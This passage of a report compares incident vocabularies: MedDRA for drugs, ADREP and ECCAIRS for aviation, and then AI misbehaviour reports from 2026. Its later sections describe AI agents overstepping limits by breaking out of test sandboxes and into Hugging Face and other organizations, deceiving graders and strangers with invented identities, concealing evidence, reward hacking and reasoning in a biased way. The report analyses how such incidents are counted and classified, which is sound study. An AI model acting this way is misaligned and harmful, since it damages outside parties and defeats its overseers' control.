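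Some inconsistency will remain, but MedDRA's maintainers have found a way to reduce the harm. Mozzicato acknowledges that the list's size and detail, and some of its groupings, can make related reports hard to find and combine. Partly for this reason, Standardised MedDRA Queries were developed. Each is a ready-made group of preferred terms that relate to one condition, wherever those terms sit in the hierarchy. The queries covered nearly 70 topics in 2009, and by September 2022 there were 110 top-level queries.

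When regulators investigated a rare clotting disorder after certain COVID-19 vaccines, for example, analysts could use an existing query, Embolic and thrombotic events, to collect relevant reports. One coder might have chosen a term for a clot in the leg, another a term for a clot in the lung, and a third a term for a stroke. The coders didn't have to agree exactly, as long as each chose a term the query included.

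The queries need their own upkeep, because a new preferred term may belong in several of them. MSSO made 202 such changes in version 25.1 and 255 in version 29.0. Analysts must also choose between a narrow search, which misses some cases, and a broad one, which includes some that don't belong. No query will find a report whose coder chose a term from an unrelated part of the list.

### How ICAO keeps up ADREP

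ADREP has no subscribers, and member states' contributions to ICAO's budget pay for the section that maintains it. The outside experts on ICAO's joint team with CAST presumably work on their employers' time.

This costs users little, so even a poor country or a small airline can afford the list. But ICAO earns nothing extra when another airline adopts ADREP terms, whereas a new MedDRA subscriber helps pay for the next version. The section has to compete for money with everything else that ICAO's members want from the budget. This can go wrong, as it did with the ADREP database, for which ICAO was short of staff and states lent none. Entering reports is a different task from revising definitions, but both depend on experts whom somebody else pays.

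ADREP has no equivalent of MedDRA's spring and autumn releases, to which every user must switch. A six-monthly schedule would suit ADREP less well, because authorities that rarely investigate accidents would face a new version each time they did. National databases and company systems would also need updating, often for terms that nobody in the country would use. New kinds of accident are rarer than new diseases and medicines, and the narrative kept with the codes can include details for which there is no term.

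But the slower pace can make comparisons harder. Before birds became an occurrence category in 2008, anyone who wanted to compare bird strikes with other categories had to collect the cases from more detailed codes or from narratives.

Users seem to have more trouble with ADREP's complexity than with its age. It has far fewer terms than MedDRA, but an aviation coder has to choose several for one accident and put them in order, while a drug coder often needs only one. Even the trained investigators in Pouliquen's test sometimes skipped the definitions, and ICAO's Asia-Pacific office hoped to get more reports with a simple spreadsheet. Reporters who find the full list too difficult would gain little from more frequent revisions and would probably gain more from a shorter form.

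## The software that carried the vocabularies into daily use

An investigator who codes an accident once in five years is unlikely to remember a taxonomy, but can still pick terms from a menu. ECCAIRS put ADREP's terms into menus, and the European Commission gave the software free to aviation authorities in and outside Europe. About 45 states had installed it by January 2009. ECCAIRS has since moved to the web, which makes reporting to ICAO easier, but most states outside Europe now have to pay to run a national database on it.

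### Databases that could not exchange reports

According to the project history published by ECCAIRS, the European Commission began a study of incident reporting in 1989, and the study recommended a European centre to coordinate the mandatory systems. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), then looked into combining safety data from states' existing, incompatible systems. It also wanted to offer software to states that had no computer system for reports.

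The European Commission's *Proposal for a directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000) cites a study by the pilots' federation IFALPA, which found that few member states collected mandatory reports and even fewer stored or analyzed them. The existing databases could not connect with one another. The Commission wrote that states had not known of incidents in other member states, and that similar circumstances later led to a fatal accident.

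The JRC's task was to let states exchange reports without replacing their existing systems. This probably made the project much easier to accept, because countries could keep databases they had spent years building, and those without one could use the JRC's program. Representatives of seven states, the Commission and ICAO supervised the pilot project. The JRC showed in 1995 that the idea was feasible, and SKYbrary's *European Co-ordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS)* (2025) dates the first release of the software to 1998.

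The JRC built the program around ADREP, although the Commission could have asked for a new European taxonomy. Using ADREP let states send their reports to ICAO automatically. The Commission had a reason to make this treaty duty easier, since it admitted that states were meeting it in a way that was "far from satisfactory". CORDIS's *Coordination centre for the mandatory reporting of air incidents* describes later phases of the project, which extended the system across ten member states and converted its data from the 1987 version of ADREP to ADREP 2000.

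### How the program reached ICAO and its members

ICAO converted its ADREP database to ECCAIRS in 2003 and started operating with it on 1 January 2004, according to *Introduction to ECCAIRS* (Bernandersson, 2015). From then on, a state that installed ECCAIRS used the same program and terms as the organization it reported to.

The Commission gave the software free to states outside the European Union. ICAO asked the Commission for copies of the installation kit and sent them to its regional offices, according to the Council of the European Union's *Common European Papers* (2008). A government without a safety database could thus start coding reports in one that already included ADREP.

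ICAO's *Reference and Use of the Integrated Statistical Database* (2009) gives the clearest count of users. As of January 2009, some 45 states and 7 international organizations had installed the software and reported occurrences to ICAO in the software's format. These states no longer had to fill in ICAO's forms by hand, and ICAO thought its data had become more complete and current as a result.

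Forty-five states were still less than a quarter of ICAO's members, and most of them were probably European. If all 27 countries then in the European Union had installed the program, along with Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, only about 15 users were elsewhere. A directive also required the European states to exchange reports. The count therefore shows that free software and a legal duty worked well together, but it is weaker evidence of what free software could do alone.

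At ICAO's world meeting of investigators in October 2008, the European states asked the meeting to urge every state to adopt ADREP as "the sole aviation occurrence taxonomy". They also proposed a note in Annex 13 that would name ECCAIRS and encourage states to use it. According to ICAO's *(Draft) Report to Plenary on Agenda Item 4* (2008), the meeting instead urged states to adopt "an ADREP compatible taxonomy", and the note in the annex recommended an ADREP-compatible system without naming one. Delegates had raised problems with older national systems, software that was not available in all of ICAO's official languages, money, and training.

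The weaker wording may have helped ADREP. A state with its own database could adopt compatible terms with modest effort, but if the recommendation had been to switch programs, it might have ignored both the new program and the terms.

### How the software limited the vocabulary

Once many authorities were using software with the terms built in, ICAO had to consider the software before changing the terms. According to the Council of the European Union, the taxonomy stayed "fairly unchanged" after 2004 to make ECCAIRS 4 easier for other bodies to adopt. Most requests for changes came from users of the software, who wanted to record minor incidents better.

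How quickly they got a change depended on its type. A new value, such as another kind of airport event, only adds a line to a menu, and the 2007 revision added several. A new field changes the structure of the database, so it had to wait for the next release of the program. Release 4.3, due in October 2008, was to add fields for ground operations and sections on maintenance and bird strikes.

| Year | Software | Change to the terms |
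|---|---|---|
| 1998 | First release | Used the 1987 version of ADREP |
| 2004 | ECCAIRS 4, now also at ICAO | ADREP 2000 |
| 2007 | Release 4.2.7 | New values, no new fields |
| 2008 | Release 4.3 (as planned) | New fields and sections |
| 2011 | ECCAIRS 5 | Could also hold rail and maritime taxonomies |
| 2015 | ECCAIRS 5 | Overhaul of the aviation taxonomy |
| 2020 | ECCAIRS 2 | Terms updated centrally for all users |

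For ECCAIRS 5, the JRC separated the reporting program from its vocabulary. Bernandersson explains that each repository, the environment a user connects to, has one taxonomy loaded. Railway and maritime authorities could use the same software with their own taxonomies, so other fields no longer had to write their own reporting programs.

### The move to ECCAIRS 2

ECCAIRS 2 is newer than ECCAIRS 5. ICAO and EASA call every version before the rebuild ECCAIRS 1, whatever number it had at the time.

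The old program was free but took some skill to run. Each authority installed it on its own computers and had to upgrade the taxonomy itself. ICAO's *ADREP/ECCAIRS* advertised a technical course for the people who would set up the program, which required them to know databases well and was described as unsuitable for flight investigators. A small investigation office would therefore have needed an IT specialist as well.

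In 2017 the Commission and EASA agreed to move the technical work from the JRC to EASA and to rebuild the program as a central web service. According to ICAO's *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026), the reasons were outdated technology, high maintenance costs and a limited user interface. EASA redeveloped the program in 2019 and 2020 and began introducing it to its member states in 2021. Users now reach it through a browser, and EASA installs new terms once for everyone, whereas MedDRA's users need two months and a coordinated date to install theirs.

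EASA had hoped authorities would finish moving to the new modules by the end of March 2021, but the changeover took longer. Italy began using ECCAIRS 2 as its main reporting system on 1 January 2022, according to *Information Sources*, a page from an Italian safety review. The United Kingdom, by then outside the European Union, announced its move in 2025.

ICAO was also late in moving to ECCAIRS 2. It signed a working arrangement with the European Union in May 2023, and on 15 April 2025 it wrote to states, announcing its own platform and inviting them to use it. It moved more than 45,000 records from the old system.

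The old program has received no new features, security patches or taxonomy updates since 2019, according to Uniting Aviation's *ECCAIRS 2*, an article in ICAO's magazine. Authorities that stayed with it could code reports only with the terms of 2019, while those that had switched had newer ones. UK CAA's *ECCAIRS2* (2025) lists access to the latest taxonomy releases as one benefit of the British regulator's move.

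### The path of a report

In the earlier example, a worker backs a baggage loader into an airliner and dents a door. EASA's *Effective Aviation Safety Occurrence Reporting Systems* lists several ways her employer, a ground handling firm, can report the dent to the national authority. If the firm has few reports, it can fill in a web form or a PDF. If it has its own safety software, it can upload a data file or connect the software to the authority's system so that nobody has to retype reports. Colavita, who manages EASA's work with Asia and the Pacific, says in *E2 in support of Annex 13 & Annex 19 SARPs* that more than 1,000 safety systems already send reports automatically.

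The firm's safety officer writes a headline and a short narrative in his own words. He fills in the coded fields from menus, selecting ground handling as the occurrence category. If he submits the report as a data file, his software can first check it against a formal set of rules. The check can catch an empty required field or a value that is not on the list, but, as with MedDRA codes, it cannot detect a valid term that is wrong for the event.

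The authority then stores the firm's submission as an original report, which nobody can edit. It corrects the coding in a copy, called a validated report, and attaches that copy to an occurrence, which may be new or already in the database. If the airliner's captain also reported the dent, the authority attaches both reports to the same occurrence, so an analyst counting dented doors counts it only once. Anyone who doubts a code can look up the original report to see what the reporter first wrote.

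The authority shares only the finished occurrence with the European Central Repository, not the original or the validated report, so analysts in other countries see the version that a trained person has checked.

A report of a dented door stays within Europe, but the investigating state must also report to ICAO any accident that Annex 13 covers, such as the airliner that slid off a runway in Kenya. ICAO's platform has web forms for the notification, the preliminary report and the data report. The state can fill them in online or upload a completed PDF, and only the state and ICAO can see its entries.

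### A shorter list for airlines

An airline's safety office needs fewer fields than a crash investigator. The Network of Analysts, a European group, therefore defined a subset of the taxonomy called the Reduced Interface Taxonomy. It contains a little over 280 fields, according to ECCAIRS's *RIT-E5X Data Files*. These include the fields that European law makes mandatory, and the rest are fields that the aviation community considered essential.

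Someone reporting a minor event, such as a dented door, doesn't fill in all 280 fields. The British regulator, the CAA, explains that some fields are always mandatory and others only under certain conditions. Questions about the runway surface, for example, don't apply to an aircraft parked at a gate.

The subset has its own file format, E5X, short for ECCAIRS 5 Exchange. ECCAIRS (2015) describes it as a one-way format. A company's software produces the file and an authority's ECCAIRS reads it, but ECCAIRS can't produce one. A supplier of airline safety software therefore has to support only one format to serve customers across Europe. The technical description was in its tenth version by July 2015, so suppliers could build to it four months before the European regulation took effect.

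An airline may record details that the subset leaves out. Those details stay in the airline's own database unless someone adds them to the narrative, and even then an analyst at the authority cannot search for them by code. This limitation seems acceptable, since the full taxonomy would probably have produced more empty fields and more guesses.

In 2016, the JRC also opened an online reporting service for organizations and individuals. *New service for reporting aviation safety occurrences* (2016) presents it as a way to save national authorities money by shortening the work of collecting and converting reports in different formats. An authority doesn't have to convert a term that the reporter picked from its own menu.

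### Three ways to report to ICAO

ICAO now offers its member states a free online form, a full national database, and a connection from a system they already have. All three deliver reports in ADREP terms.

| | Free online form | Full national database | Bridge from the state's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gets | An account for sending and editing its reports to ICAO | Its own copy of ECCAIRS 2 | An automatic link that translates its records |
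| Agreement needed | None with EASA | Service agreement with EASA | Technical support from EASA |
| Yearly fee | None | €10,000 to €183,000 | None listed |
| Main limit | No national database or analysis tools | Cost | Depends on how well the two lists match |

EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2* recommends the free form to states with few IT resources or no structured reporting system yet. It suggests that some will start with the form and buy a full database later. This is plausible for a country whose air traffic is growing, but a country with one reportable accident every few years would gain little from its own database. The free form collects only information that Annex 13 already requires.

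The cheapest paid version costs €10,000 a year and handles only accident and incident investigations. A state that wants airlines and airports to report everyday incidents through the system must pay at least €55,000.

### The United States and the cost of translation

ADREP, like MedDRA, began as one country's working list. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, had been coding them in a computer system for some time when ICAO designed ADREP, and the 1976 version of ADREP adopted the NTSB's coding structure. ICAO added a field for the narrative and a means of translating the codes into English, French and Spanish. According to the Council of the European Union, ADREP started with about 5,000 occurrences, some of them converted from NTSB data.

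ICAO then revised the structure several times. The 1976 version allowed two events for each accident, a trigger and a consequence. The 1987 version allowed five, and replaced a fixed list of factors with a branching one. ADREP 2000 described human factors in much more detail. A country with decades of its own records has good reason not to follow every change, because its searches and statistics rely on the old codes. The bridge suits countries like the United States, which still keeps its accident records in a national database.

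A bridge needs a table that matches each national code to an ADREP term. Matching is difficult where one list is more detailed than the other, as it is when recoding reports between WHO-ART and MedDRA. If the national list has a single code for leaving the runway, for example, that code doesn't show whether the aircraft went off the side or the end. The program must then send a vaguer term or leave the choice to someone who reads the narrative.

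Differences in structure can cause bigger problems. Suppose an investigator codes four events in order: a landing gear leg breaks, the aircraft leaves the runway, a wing hits a sign, and fuel catches fire. The original ADREP could hold only two events, so an analyst searching for fires after runway excursions might never have found the accident.

The American occurrence categories should translate most accurately, because the American partnership CAST helped write ICAO's categories. Causes are probably the hardest to translate, since Pouliquen's coders agreed least on them even when they all used the same list.

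### Entry tools for drug reports

Drug regulators also provide software for organizations that have none. EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected side effects, has a web tool called EVWEB that small companies can use to write and send case reports. The FDA has a web portal where companies can type in their reports if they can't send them straight from a database. National drug agencies can use VigiFlow, which the Uppsala centre UMC runs, to manage case reports and send them to WHO's global database. Small drug agencies use VigiFlow in roughly the way small aviation authorities use ECCAIRS.

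These tools probably contributed less to the spread of MedDRA than ECCAIRS did to the spread of ADREP. Large drug companies, which send most of the reports, use commercial safety databases from competing suppliers. Each supplier builds MedDRA into its product under a subscription, so a company can change suppliers and keep its vocabulary. Most aviation authorities that code in ADREP use the same program, so they depend much more on whoever runs it.

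### What shared software costs

A state pays EASA more as it collects more reports. In Colavita's price list, €55,000 a year covers up to 100 reports a month and €183,000 covers up to 10,000. (ICAO's slides put the lower limit at 200.) A state that used its whole allowance would pay about €46 per report at the bottom of this scale and about €1.50 at the top. If the limits are strict, a state that persuades its pilots to file 101 reports a month instead of 100 will see its annual bill double to €110,000. MedDRA avoids this problem by basing its fees on a company's revenue.

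The fees are still much lower than the cost of developing a national system, which Colavita estimates at several million euros, plus maintenance. He represents the agency that sells the subscription, so his estimate may be high, but even €1.1 million would pay for twenty years of the €55,000 version. States that ran a free national database on the old program have the most cause for complaint, because they must now pay, build their own system, or settle for a form that sends reports only to ICAO.

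The effects of depending on one operator are harder to estimate. When Europe stopped updating the old software in 2019, ICAO and every state that used it were left with a program that nobody was improving, and ICAO did not announce the replacement until 2025. States outside Europe had no vote on the rebuild. According to Uniting Aviation, EASA has limited staff to bring new users onto the full version and accepts them first come, first served.

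A central service also puts many countries' confidential reports in one place, so a single break-in could expose more of them. EASA keeps the national repositories separate, requires a second code at login, and regularly has testers try to break in. A small authority would have struggled to protect its own server this well, especially if the server ran software without security patches.

ECCAIRS 2 lets authorities add local terms to the taxonomy, which is useful when, for example, a country has a type of aircraft operation that few others have. But a local term has no meaning in another country's database, and an authority that adds many of them gradually returns to a private vocabulary. MedDRA's users have to request new terms, which is slower but keeps one list for everyone.

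Finally, users have to find the right entry in a menu, and occasional users also have to remember how to log in. ICAO provides user guides, a chart of user roles and regional workshops to help. Even so, in August 2026, more than twenty years after adopting ECCAIRS, ICAO still described a "high number of States" in its workshop slides as not fully compliant with their ADREP reporting duties.

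## How developers and evaluators now describe AI misbehavior

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organizations or people during cybersecurity tests. (An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI called the conduct misaligned and AISI called it unsanctioned. Anthropic first blamed mainly the test setup, then six weeks later blamed its models too. A shared vocabulary would have to reconcile these terms, as well as differences in what each organization counted and how bad it judged the conduct to be.

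### Four reports on three sets of events

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents that should have been cut off from the internet and from one another got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the same agents with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

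The OpenAI case led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access enabled.

AISI, a government body that tests AI models, covers 122 test runs of seven models in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

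| Report | Terms for the behavior | What it counts | How it grades severity | What it sets aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misaligned behavior, reward hacking | Servers, code repositories, test tasks | By the systems and data that agents reached | A separate review of how it handles alignment incidents |
| METR | Attack, cheating, unsanctioned communication | Agents, messages, transcripts | Two scales, in a separate catalogue | Earlier events in training, later attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
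| Anthropic, July | Unauthorized access, operational failure | Runs, incidents, organizations | By comparing impact in words | Names of the victims, most transcripts |
| AISI | Unsanctioned action | Runs and actions | By potential for real-world harm | Lesser actions, left to a technical report |

Someone classifying these reports would find actions against outsiders in all three, but an "escape" only in OpenAI's case, because Claude went through an open path and AISI's agents had permission to be online. An AI vocabulary could have separate terms for how an agent reached an outside system and what it did there, much as ADREP has different event codes for a broken landing gear and a runway excursion.

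### Agents, runs, actions or victims

METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI counted what the agents reached, including 41 of Hugging Face's server workers (processes that handle datasets) and four private code repositories. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These figures can all be right because they count different things, but reports in a database that accepted any of them as "the number of incidents" could not be meaningfully compared.

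Even the number of incidents is debatable. OpenAI's agents improvised a way to exchange messages in May and took over an internal system in June. In July they attacked Hugging Face and then OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats the earlier events as a prelude to the intrusion, but someone classifying the events could reasonably record several separate incidents.

Anthropic grouped its cases by target, so it counted six runs as three incidents because four of them attacked the same organization. AISI listed 19 actions in 10 runs and warned that these were not separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained activity. Grouping them by target would probably have given AISI a much smaller total.

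The choice of denominator can distort rates even more. Anthropic's six runs were among 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI's ten were among 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but Anthropic searched a large collection of evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, while AISI repeated a single exercise with internet access switched on.

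In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving one more run, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, although Claude's behavior had not changed.

AISI's figures allow a somewhat better comparison, because both models faced the same exercise. One of the ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs in total, so the other nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43. The runs weren't independent, however, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

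### Disagreement about causes

Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. It relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgment. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause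 harm.

A third label came from the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, where an AI-generated summary in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) called the events a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. Within six weeks of Anthropic's first post, someone classifying the events could have found published support for three different causes.

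The events were less disputed, although the reported details changed too. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

OpenAI and METR also disagree about why agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the answers to test tasks, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. If a vocabulary had separate terms for stealing answers and for manipulating a scorer, two well-informed teams might code this attack differently. The coders Pouliquen and colleagues studied had the same difficulty with the causes of aircraft accidents. Coders of AI incidents also have to interpret pages of reasoning written by the agents.

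### Severity of harm and severity of conduct

Anthropic ranked the incidents differently in its two reports. In July it judged that Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact, because of the data it reached. In September it rated each model's conduct from green to red. Mythos 5 received the worst ratings, including two reds for ignoring evidence that its environment was real, while Opus 4.7 received only green and yellow. The rankings don't contradict each other, because the first is based on harm and the second on how worrying the model's behavior was.

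AISI judged each action by its potential to cause harm, so it treated the failed attack on the software project as serious even though it found no resulting harm. Some actions did have limited effects. Willison (2026), a blogger who reproduced parts of AISI's technical report, shows that a suspicious member of the public ran the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

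METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) scores conduct on two scales, overreach and deception. It defines overreach as how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope, and deception as the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. The two scales distinguish an agent that openly exceeds its permission from one that stays within it but lies about the result.

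The word "knowingly" makes the first scale hard to apply. According to Anthropic's July account, Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, so its actions would score fairly low for overreach. Under the September account, the same actions would score much higher. AISI could not tell when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A definition based only on what the agent did would be easier to apply consistently, but it would omit what the agent knew, which most readers want to know.

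Drug reports record severity in fields outside MedDRA. AI reports could do the same, with separate fields for actual harm, how far the agent exceeded its permission, and concealment.

### Terms in system cards and incident reports

A system card is a document in which a developer reports results from tests of a model's abilities and behavior, usually published when the model is released. System cards cover some of the same subjects as incident reports. Anthropic wrote that it had already described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in system cards. For example, Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. The table shows the terms that four organizations used in 2026 for three kinds of conduct.

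| Conduct | OpenAI | Anthropic | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a scorer | Reward hacking, cheating | Reward hacking | Cheating | None in its post |
| Exceeding authorization | Out-of-bounds probing, unauthorized communication | Unauthorized access, recklessness | Overreach | Unsanctioned action |
| Deceiving or hiding | Deception attempts | Concealing evidence, evading oversight | Deception | Deception, social engineering |

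OpenAI and Anthropic both use the term "reward hacking", but they may not apply it to the same behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to decide what counts as reward hacking because developers sometimes want a model to find a clever shortcut. If the test rewarded profit, OpenAI might well have classed Claude Fable 5's price-fixing as reward hacking, whereas Anthropic used it as an example of biased reasoning.

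The terms for exceeding authorization overlap only partly. "Unauthorized access" describes an event, while "recklessness" describes a disposition that may have led to it. OpenAI wrote in a summary of its report that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", a phrase that covers nearly every kind of misbehavior. A vocabulary could include terms at all these levels, as MedDRA does for symptoms, but it would need rules on which level to use for counting.

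"Deception" is the most troublesome term because the organizations use it for acts against different victims. OpenAI found that models tried to deceive automated graders but found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. METR's examples include lying to users and erasing evidence. AISI's agent deceived strangers on the internet and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Anthropic wrote that Claude did not try to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents, one of which involved the same model as AISI's worst case. Separate terms for deceiving a grader, a user and an outsider would remove much of this confusion.

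### Whether rates can be compared

Published rates of misbehavior can hardly be compared between companies, because their definitions, tests and searches differ. An outside evaluator can apply one method to every company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. This makes a common assessment possible, but METR's list of incidents still can't show which company has the most, because the entries come from public documents such as system cards, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. A company that searches carefully and reports candidly will have more entries on the list.

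A company can compare its successive models more reliably if it gives each one the same test. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

The improvement is large, but it may not carry over to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was unsure how worrying the remaining 30 percent was. The comparison will also become less informative as the company trains against this type of failure, because a lower score could then mean that the models have learned the test.

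### Coding two disclosures to one term

A draft term might be "Unauthorized action against an outside party", defined as an AI system acting on another party's computers, accounts or staff without that party's permission and in a way that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

Anthropic's and AISI's worst cases with Mythos 5 are well suited to trying out this term because they involve the same model but different testers. In Anthropic's case, the model published malicious software to a public registry, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The fields below largely follow METR's list of what an investigation should establish, as reported by The Decoder.

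| Field | Anthropic's case | AISI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Draft term | Applies | Applies |
| Outcome | Completed | Attempted, blocked by a person |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Limits stated to the agent | None on where to search | None on contacting people |
| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
| Concealment | None found | False identities, edited posts |
| Other agents | None involved | Left a message for later agents |
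| Did the agent know the target was real? | Disputed | Unknown |
| Could it solve the task within scope? | No intended solution in scope | Not stated for this run |
| How often | One run, number of attempts not stated | Nine of 43 runs had some unsanctioned action |

The draft term fits both cases but doesn't distinguish an attack that worked from one that a maintainer stopped. The FDA's 2003 proposal covered medication errors that were caught in time, and an AI vocabulary would likewise need a way to mark misbehavior that someone intercepted.

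Anthropic never told Claude which systems were part of the exercise, and AISI did not tell its agent to leave people alone. But in the Hugging Face case, METR found that OpenAI's instructions clearly limited agents to one specified vulnerability. Breaking a stated rule and failing to infer an obvious one probably have different remedies, so a coder should record whether anyone stated the limit.

The last two rows contain the most damaging gaps. AISI reported that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but didn't say in its post whether this happened in the worst case. Anthropic didn't say in its July post how many times Claude attempted that exercise. Without those facts, an analyst can't tell how much of the behavior to attribute to an impossible task, or whether one harmful run was one in thousands or the usual result.

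The best entry for what the agent knew is probably "unknown" in both columns. Anthropic's change of mind shows why ADREP's rule against guessing would make sense here too.

### Tests and use

MedDRA covers both clinical trials and marketed drugs, so a company can track nausea under one term from the first trial volunteers to ordinary patients. Reports of AI misbehavior should likewise use the same terms in testing and deployment, and record the setting in a separate field. For example, an agent's attack on an outside system should get the same term whether it happens in a test or in a customer's office.

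A report needs at least two fields for the setting, because a test can harm organizations outside it. Hugging Face, which was not taking part in OpenAI's evaluation, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose agent it was, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's report would be coded as a test and Hugging Face's as an attack on a working service. Someone would then have to link the two, as aviation authorities do when a captain and a ground handler report the same dented door.

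Victims of AI misbehavior won't always provide a report separate from the developer's. Anthropic's July post described break-ins at three organizations, and the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed them. A drug company also has an interest in how its trials turn out, but patients feel side effects such as nausea, and a doctor usually hears about them. In an AI test, the developer may be the only witness, and it also sells the product, chooses the term for the misbehavior and decides how widely to search for incidents.

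AI tests also differ more from normal use than late-stage drug trials typically do. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A finding about the bare model may therefore be a poor guide to how often the product misbehaves, though it does show what could happen if the safeguards failed.

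The behavior also depended on the tasks. OpenAI's evaluation included 898 tasks, 198 of which (22 percent) no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Another laboratory that ran the same model on solvable tasks, with less reasoning allowed, might have seen almost none of this behavior and honestly reported that the model was well behaved.

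### What outsiders can check

A drug regulator can ask a company for a trial's protocol, and an accident investigator can examine the wreckage. METR had unusually good access for an outsider, with six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI also withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

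METR took no payment, but it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and it said this affected its judgment during editing and redaction. It also had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but could not rule them out.

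Outside evaluators can also lose access altogether. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The public evidence that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's own simulation. AISI had independently documented Mythos 5's worst conduct, but could not repeat its exercise on Mythos 5.1 before release.

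## What AI incident laws require reports to say

The developers and evaluators who reported AI misbehavior in 2026 chose their own words. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires AI companies to report certain incidents, but none of these laws specifies terms for describing what an AI system did. The laws also cover very few incidents. For example, according to a California official, OpenAI had no duty to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

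### Europe's two duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one reporting duty for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the most capable models. Article 73 covers the sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must notify a national market surveillance authority of any serious incident arising from the system's use. The provider must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

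An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary, also includes incidents that "may cause" such harm, which the Act's definition does not.

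The reporting duty was due to start in August 2026. The European Commission gave companies a draft guide and form about ten months before that, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to a National Law Review article from July 2026, amendments that took effect that month postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The reporting duty is presumably postponed too, since it applies only to high-risk systems.

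The draft form's five sections cover administrative information, the system and the incident, among other things. The law firm A&O Shearman says the Commission wants to align its monitoring with the OECD's common reporting framework. The form could therefore still bring a list of terms into European reports, even though the Act doesn't require one.

Some incidents will be reported on other forms. If a bank's AI system malfunctions, the bank may have to report a major technology incident under a separate financial law, which has its own templates. The AI Act requires an additional report only if fundamental rights are involved, for example if the system discriminated in approving loans. The same malfunction in a bank and in a recruitment agency could produce two records that are hard to compare.

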